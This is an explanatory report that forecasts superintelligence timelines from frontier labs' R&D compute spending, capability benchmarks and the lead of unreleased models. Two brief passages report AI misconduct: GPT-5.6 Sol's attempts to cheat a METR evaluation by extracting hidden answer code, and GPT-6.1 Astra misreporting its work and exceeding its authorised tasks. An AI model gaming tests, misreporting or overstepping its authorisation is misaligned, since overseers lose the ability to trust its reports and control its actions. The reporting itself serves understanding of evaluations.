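# Could superintelligence arrive within a few years? Estimating from the compute AI labs spend on research

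## What is being forecast, and the chain of estimates behind it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Forecasters disagree by decades about when one might exist, and some now argue that it could arrive within a few years.

The argument rests largely on computing power. The leading AI companies, or frontier labs (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), use most of their research computing power for work the public never sees, and they have stronger models than those they have released. They can also do a growing amount of research with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If that work makes the next models better at research, progress could keep speeding up.

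The wording of a question can greatly affect the forecast. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median year was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably fill every occupation, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the phrasing.

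### From automated coder to superintelligence

To avoid this trouble, the AI Futures Project dates a series of narrower milestones. The nearest is the automated coder, which it describes as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Under the formal test, a present-day lab with this system and no human coders must progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system may use no more than 5% of the lab's computing power.

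*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Besides coding ability, a SAR needs research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. It must have as much taste as a lab would have if every one of its researchers were as good as its best one.

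Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that matches or beats the leading human specialists at almost all mental work, and so could automate all white-collar jobs. Under the formal definition, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It does not have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

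TED-AI falls short of superintelligence because it only matches the best experts rather than far exceeding them. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if, in the same 95% of jobs, it outperforms the best human by at least twice as much as the best human outperforms the median professional.

Suppose a lab's agents write, test and launch every program so well that the lab could dismiss its engineers without slowing down. But when its researchers ask the agents which of forty proposed experiments deserve the lab's chips, the agents choose no better than a new graduate. That system is an automated coder but not a SAR. Current models already show something like this unevenness at a lower level. As part of its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design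 new evaluations for its researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), while some other capabilities kept improving exponentially.

Current agents do not appear to be automated coders either, because a lab still needs engineers for work the agents often fail at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put their unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves its models.

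Forecasting superintelligence therefore also requires estimating how long it will take to follow automated research. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence takes months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and the lab needs more chips before it can get there. The time depends heavily on how quickly AI systems gain research taste. When the AI Futures Project compared the settings of two of its forecasters, changing that parameter alone lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

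Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes seriously another possibility, that automated research only speeds up progress within the familiar kind of AI, which might matter less than many in the industry believe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or beyond, and uses the word "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues distinguish the two. In November 2026 they thought SAR likely in 2027, but gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A headline that gives a year for "superintelligence" may refer to any of these.

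### Compute and the uses that compete for it

Compute is the calculating work that AI chips do. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip that performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A chip-hour is the work of one such chip for one hour. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100 equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent.

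The same quantity can therefore appear in four units. Take 100,000 H100 equivalents running for a day:

- in chip-hours, 2.4 million
- in power, about 67 megawatts
- in dollars, $4.8 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour
- in operations, at most 8.6 × 10^24, and fewer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The conversion rates between these units change over time. According to an Epoch AI figure cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a lab with a flat chip budget could buy about 50% more computing power each year.

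Raw operations are also a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run, because agents work with long records that the chip must hold in memory and read quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6-fold figure is for theoretical capacity, and in a check on one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

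Labs use compute to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly adjusting them based on data or the results of the model's own attempts at tasks. Running a model, called inference, uses the parameters to produce an answer without changing them. A lab pays to train a version once, however many people use it, but pays to run it for every request. When a large training run ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the finished model, and those copies can do research.

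A lab divides its chips among four uses. Final training runs produce the model versions the lab releases. Experiments test ideas before those runs or apart from them, often at a much smaller scale. AI agents do research inside the lab, and customers use the rest through chat products and paid access for software developers. The first three uses count as R&D compute.

A chip can do only one of these at a time, although customers' payments help buy the next year's chips. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. This shows how much they value the agents, but giving up that compute would also mean giving up the research experiments it could have run. A forecast that counts the same chips towards both agents and experiments overstates what the lab can do.

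### Two yardsticks of capability

Compute measures what goes into research. To measure what comes out, forecasters lean on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and on METR's time horizon.

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, into one scale; Epoch AI uses 41 of them. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, so the index links older, easier tests to newer, harder ones through models that have taken both. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the steepness of its curve and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. All the capabilities and difficulties are estimated together, so a model's value can shift when new results come in. The individual values are arbitrary, because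 Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences and slopes are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule of thumb, the 20 points between those two models amount to four doublings, or a factor of 16. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved on it at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's index.

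A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a human expert needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself can keep working. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, which it enlarged from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and has each model attempt every task about eight times. It then fits a curve of the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon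 of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The horizon is given in minutes, which makes it look more exact than it is. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) said that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it also found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

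Even within software, a model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times the horizon on METR's set, and that the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is a half or a third of the METR figure. On those figures, the same model's horizon differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between two kinds of work that a lab needs.

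The ECI shares part of this weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, but warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and labs can train models against those checks. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon directly measures research taste, the skill that separates an automated coder from a SAR.

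### The chain

The forecast starts with spending and then estimates chips, AI labour, research output, the gain in capability and a date, each from the one before. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Link | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending to chips | $10 billion a year for R&D compute, at $2 per chip-hour | 5 billion chip-hours |
| Chips to AI labour | A tenth goes to agents, which need one chip-hour to do an hour of skilled human work | 500 million hours, or 250,000 people working 2,000 hours a year |
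| AI labour to research output | The extra labour doubles the lab's output, since experiments still need chips | Two years of ordinary research each year |
| Research output to capability gain | Ideas become no harder to find | Two years of ordinary progress each year |
| Capability gain to date | The chosen milestone lies two years of ordinary progress away | Arrival in one year |

Unreleased models affect this calculation in two ways. If a lab's best internal model is well ahead of its best public one, the lab's agents do better work than outsiders can observe, and the lab has less progress left to make before reaching the milestone.

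If each of the five links is off by a factor of two, and every error points in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. An estimate of one year could then mean eleven days or 32 years. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. If each link is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, all five will be too high in only one case out of 32. Independent errors of this size typically combine to a factor of about 4.7, which gives a range from two and a half months to nearly five years. But the errors may well have a common cause. A forecaster who judges agents by tasks that are easy to check will probably overrate both the labour they supply and the research it produces, and those errors would compound rather than cancel.

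Growth in computing capacity narrows the range of forecasts by bringing the latest dates forward. If a lab's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, the worldwide rate in Epoch AI's estimate, it would double every five and a half months and close a 32-fold shortfall in about 27 months. This is one reason forecasters with very different inputs can reach dates within a few years of one another. However, Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, and more chips help only if the lab lacks the capacity to run enough agents.

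The argument can fail at any link. Labs may buy chips that end up serving customers instead of research. Agents that do well on benchmarks may do much less well on a lab's real work. Ramez Naam makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. A large AI workforce may spend its time waiting for compute to run experiments. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to its model in December 2025, that change alone made its forecast date for automated coding about a year later. Each further improvement may also require more research than the one before it.

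It is unclear how much capability would be enough at the last link in the chain. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who regards the time horizon as the best single source of evidence, has asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough for an automated coder, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years.

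## Estimating how much compute a lab spends on research

Frontier labs do not routinely publish how much compute they use for research. Outsiders estimate it from what a lab spends on compute, how much electricity its data centres can draw, or how many chips its suppliers have installed for it. Only the spending figures are sometimes broken down into research and serving customers. Power and chip counts cover all of a lab's compute, so they are useful mainly for checking whether the spending figures are plausible.

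### OpenAI's compute bill for 2024

Much of the later work starts from an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI took its figures from The Information and The New York Times, whose reporters had seen documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortization spreads the cost of a purchase over several years' accounts, so $1 billion in one year implies a larger total outlay. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and counted $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. The result is about $5 billion for R&D compute and a little under $2 billion for inference.

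The R&D compute estimate depends on the guess about amortization. Counting only the booked $1 billion would lower it to $4 billion, and assuming a four-year period would raise it to $7 billion. The documents also date from before the end of the year they describe, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI considers the total about right, since OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost a great deal of money. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

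Epoch AI next estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. It shifted the window three months later because models come out some months after their training. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run in the middle of those ranges, using 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, would cost about $375 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute. This share therefore depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-4.5, whose cluster size Epoch AI inferred partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

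### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year might be an exception. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. The cost of the final runs still had to come from an estimate:

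cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilization, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second performs 9 × 10^17 operations an hour. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations therefore needs about 22 million chip-hours, which costs about $44 million at $2 per chip-hour.

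| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure covers only the compute it bought from others, so its true share may be lower.

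A company that follows the leaders should be able to copy what works and skip many experiments, which would raise the share of compute it spends on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. They have better evidence that final runs take a minority of R&D compute, which was true at all three even though OpenAI's budget was 35 times MiniMax's.

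These are shares of dollars, and the shares of operations are probably different. Experiments leave chips idle during debugging, after failed jobs and between runs, but engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. If final runs took 10% of the money and ran at 40% utilization, and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations.

### From dollars to chips, with a check against power

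At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, OpenAI's $5 billion would have bought 2.5 billion chip-hours. That is equivalent to about 285,000 chips running continuously for a year (8,760 hours).

We can test this against OpenAI's electricity capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, an average of about 0.4 gigawatts during 2024. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, needs about 1.45 kilowatts, roughly twice the 2026 world average per H100 equivalent, because newer chips do more work per watt. At that rate, 285,000 H100s would have needed 0.41 gigawatts, which is all of OpenAI's average capacity, leaving none to serve ChatGPT users.

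So the conversion gives too many chips. If R&D used the same share of power as of spending, about 74%, it ran on roughly 0.3 gigawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s. The two chip counts would agree if OpenAI paid about $2.80 per chip-hour, and one-year H100 rentals cost around $3 per chip-hour in 2023. The spending may also have covered more than chips, or the $5 billion figure may be too high. An error of about 40% is modest for this kind of forecast, but it carries over into any estimate of AI labour that starts from the same spending figure.

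Estimating compute from a lab's power capacity doesn't require a price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling shortly before. It divides the added power among those chip types and converts the result into H100 equivalents, this time using peak 8-bit operations. For the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported at the end of 2025, this gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at about 385,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

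The power method is also uncertain because a reported power figure could cover either the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including cooling and other losses. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on OpenAI's figures covering the equipment alone. If they cover the whole site, OpenAI has fewer chips than this method estimates.

Chip counts fill some of the gaps for Anthropic and Google. The only power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor with a reason to distort it. But Epoch AI estimates that a single campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total of more than a million H100 equivalents is plausible.

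Google owns most of its chips, and the difficulty is deciding which to count. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100 equivalents, assumes 69% were running at the end of 2025, and assigns 46% of those to Google DeepMind, which leaves 1.58 million. The 46% is largely guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but that half includes both the chips Google rents to outsiders such as Anthropic and companies' use of DeepMind's Gemini models.

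### The figures up to 2026

The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates with figures from the filings for Anthropic's planned share sale. The estimates of year-end fleets come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab and period | All compute | R&D compute | Fleet at end of period (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion | 385,000 |
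| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 (plan) | $50 billion | no published split | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $2.5 billion | no published split | 209,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | more than half | 1.19 million |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | no estimate |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | no published split | no estimate |
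| Google DeepMind, 2025 | no published figure | no published figure | 1.58 million |

OpenAI's compute bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but its R&D compute grew only about 1.6-fold because serving customers came to take half of the money. Anthropic's research share rose instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) takes Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026 and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access. This leaves about two-thirds of the total for R&D, up from about 50% a year earlier. Forecasts that assumed a fixed research share would have been wrong about both companies.

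The OpenAI series also shows that estimates based on projected spending may need revision. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated OpenAI's R&D compute spending for that year at about $9 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. A year later, Epoch AI put the figure at about $8 billion. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending also relied on "optimistic" projections from December. The $50 billion for 2026 is also a plan, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in testimony. If half of it went to R&D, that would be $25 billion, but OpenAI has not said how it will divide the money.

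Figures for "R&D" cover much more than figures for "R&D compute". *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 R&D spending at $15 billion. Epoch AI's later documentation puts it at $19 billion, less than half of which paid for compute. Google reports a still broader category, "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Most of it appears to be AI research, but it includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Google also gets more compute per dollar than OpenAI, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google's compute costs it under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, and thinks DeepMind may have had about as much R&D compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, or more.

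The estimate for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 also depends on the assumed price per chip-hour. At $2, its $9.9 billion bill would pay for 2.2 million H100 equivalents for the quarter, nearly double the fleet at the end of 2025. But $5 billion of that bill went on short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the average price was $2.60, the same money would pay for only 1.7 million.

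Totals for contracts that run for many years are a worse guide to current compute. Within five weeks in the autumn of 2026, the press gave at least four figures for Anthropic's future spending:

- $518 billion, which Reuters took from an earlier confidential prospectus
- up to $567 billion, from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*
- up to $807 billion, an estimate by MarketWatch that mixes firm commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out
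- $895 billion, from the amended filing.

About half of the $895 billion is due after 2030. Only $69.8 billion, about a thirteenth, is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

The big labs are still far from using all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If about 16 million were running worldwide, these five labs had 38% of the total, and OpenAI had around 11%. Meta's recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller AI developers account for much of the rest.

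### What the rest of R&D compute does

Final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. According to Denain and Wu, labs use the rest for experiments and for generating synthetic data (training material written by other models). Many of the experiments fail or are small tests that leave no usable model. Labs also train models that they never release, but no source gives the share of compute that goes to those, so the spending figures do not show that the other nine-tenths produced stronger models than the ones OpenAI released.

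GPT-5 illustrates how research spending can grow without producing a bigger model. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D spending was rising. Labs had found ways to get much more out of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods let a lab cut spending on initial training from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance with $2 million of post-training. Developing these methods took many experiments. But a lab may also train a large model and use it only to produce data for a smaller one, so some of the compute that didn't go into training released models may well have gone into strong unreleased ones.

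The division between experiment compute and agent compute is even less clear, because no frontier lab has published it. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports, and has not disclosed the allocation. Its $5.9 billion for the first half of 2026 includes final runs, experiments, research agents and its staff's other uses of Claude. If final runs took 10% to 23% of that, as at the three companies above, $4.6 billion to $5.3 billion remains for everything else.

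Agents probably used little of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, when they could do few research tasks unaided. Their share must have grown since, but there is no good basis for estimating how much. Agents would have cost about $0.6 billion in six months if they used 10% of Anthropic's $5.9 billion, and $2.4 billion if they used 40%. Estimates of AI labour would differ fourfold between those cases, even without uncertainty about how well the agents work. Even a lab's own records may not cleanly separate the compute used by research agents from the compute used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, so much of the computing also consists of running the model.

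### Whether the growth can continue to 2028

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Growth in 2027 looks fairly secure because the labs contract for capacity well ahead. Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If its spending kept quadrupling a year, Anthropic would spend roughly $100 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, and the $69.8 billion already due covers most of that.

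Anthropic also has the money to pay for compute. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it has spent little of the $141 billion it has raised. Lenders have been willing to fund equipment too. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

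The Information has taken the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion; Epoch AI's figure is $38 billion. There are signs of financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. Epoch AI's view is more convincing for the next year or so, because the money for large projects is already committed. Those commitments are weaker evidence about 2028, when the sums would be several times larger.

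The supply of chips limits how fast a lab's compute can grow, and more money can raise that limit only slowly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's fleet quadrupled. A lab can grow faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 43% at the end of 2028, which is possible. If all five large labs grew that fast, they would need 91%, leaving few chips to rent from anyone else.

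Tripling the world's stock of compute each year is a demanding assumption. Doing so in 2025 took a rise of about 70% in capital spending. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Two more years of 70% growth would bring it to $2.9 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of this spending, including on data-centre leases and power contracts, buys capacity for later years. A rise in spending therefore does not mean an equal rise in working chips that year.

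The electricity required makes the jump to 2028 look even harder. OpenAI expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025. Another year at that rate would bring it to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The extra 18 gigawatts would cost about $680 billion at Epoch AI's price and $900 billion at Huang's. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to support a little over 20 gigawatts for several labs together through 2028. New sites also need grid connections and permits, which take time to obtain. In June 2026 American energy regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres.

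Continued growth to 2028 is therefore likely, but three- or fourfold growth in that year would require the industry to build much faster than it has planned. A slowdown would not stop research, because even flat capital spending would add to the stock of chips for years, as Epoch AI points out. Labs would have to choose more often between using compute for research and serving customers, whose demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic already faces that choice. In the first half of 2026, it kept about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use, even though customers wanted more than it could supply.

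## Estimating how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

A forecast based only on public models starts too low. The size of the error depends on the release gap, which is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of its best public one.

People use "the gap" to mean at least two things: the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and the capability lead, which is how much better the best internal model is than the best public one on a given day. A long delay does not guarantee a large lead. If a lab finishes a model in January that is no better than the one it already sells, and releases it in December, the delay is eleven months but the lead is zero.

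Labs never intend to release some internal models, so these have no release delay to measure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a system only in-house for its entire lifetime. A lab might train a large model to produce data for a smaller one, or keep a "helpful-only" version of a model without safeguards for testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The large model could be far ahead of the public one at research, while the helpful-only version may be no more capable.

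### How long labs have held models back

The best-known cases start from different events, so their delays are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial training ended around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form, Q*, existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result announced in July 2025 | Possible by the end of 2025, OpenAI said | About 5 months on that plan |
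| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use on 24 February 2026 | Announced on 7 April, for selected partners only | 6 weeks to the announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October 2026 | Shelved in September 2026 | Open-ended |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* After initial training, GPT-4 still had to go through post-training and testing, so OpenAI had a finished product for only part of the seven months. The six weeks for Mythos Preview start much later in development, when Anthropic's staff began to use an early version. Measured from the end of initial training, its delay would be longer, so delays have shortened less than the table shows.

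A lead is also hard to measure if a lab releases an improved successor instead of the original model. The original then never has a release date, and we have to ask when the public got the same ability. This could apply to an experimental model that OpenAI announced in July 2025, which it said had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that it was a general-purpose model with very little olympiad-specific work behind it, and that a public release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He later promised a "much better version" in the coming months, The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports.

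Soon after the olympiad result, Acharya and Delaney used this model in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to argue that labs increasingly keep internal systems that are considerably more advanced than public ones. The model is good evidence of a lead in mathematics, but a system can be months ahead at proofs and have a much smaller lead in the work a lab needs its agents to do.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The model's *System Card* (2026) was the first Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. In late June, four months after internal use began, the public still could not use the model.

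According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the United States also delayed the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable that year by placing export controls on it, and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The term "released" may need a definition, because labs can release a model in more than one form. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model.

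OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model misreported what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes the release as cancelled rather than postponed. We can't infer how capable the model is from whether its release was shelved or cancelled. Its faults could make it less useful as a research agent, because its users would have to check more of its work.

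According to The Indian Express, Anthropic, too, had three unreleased models by the autumn of 2026, plus another it had held back since 2022. The 2022 model is presumably far weaker than anything on sale today, so counting unreleased models is a poor way to estimate the lead.

### Turning a delay into a capability lead

If capability grows steadily, the average lead is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay. At 15 ECI points a year, roughly the recent pace of the frontier, a six-week delay gives a lead of 15 × 6/52, or about 1.7 points. At twice that pace, the lead is about 3.5 points.

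| Delay | Lead at 15 points a year | Lead at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 months | 5 | 10 |
| 7 months | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 10 months | 12.5 | 25 |

The gap in capability can therefore double while the delay stays the same. As a rule of thumb, 5 points equal one doubling of METR's time horizon, so an unreleased model with a lead of 1.7 points can handle tasks about 27% longer than the public model can, and one with a lead of 3.5 points can handle tasks about 62% longer.

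These are averages, and the lead on any particular day may be different. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases each one six weeks after finishing it. The lab is 5 points ahead of the public for those six weeks, then has no lead for the next eleven weeks or so. The average is still 1.7 points, but a forecaster who assumed that figure would be wrong on any given day, because the lead is always either 5 points or zero.

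Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. Anthropic called its test results a "striking leap" over those of Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, and found that the gains were above the earlier trend. Multiplying the six-week delay before the announcement by an average pace would therefore underestimate the lead. When a lab publishes scores for an unreleased model, it is better to compare them with the scores of its best public model.

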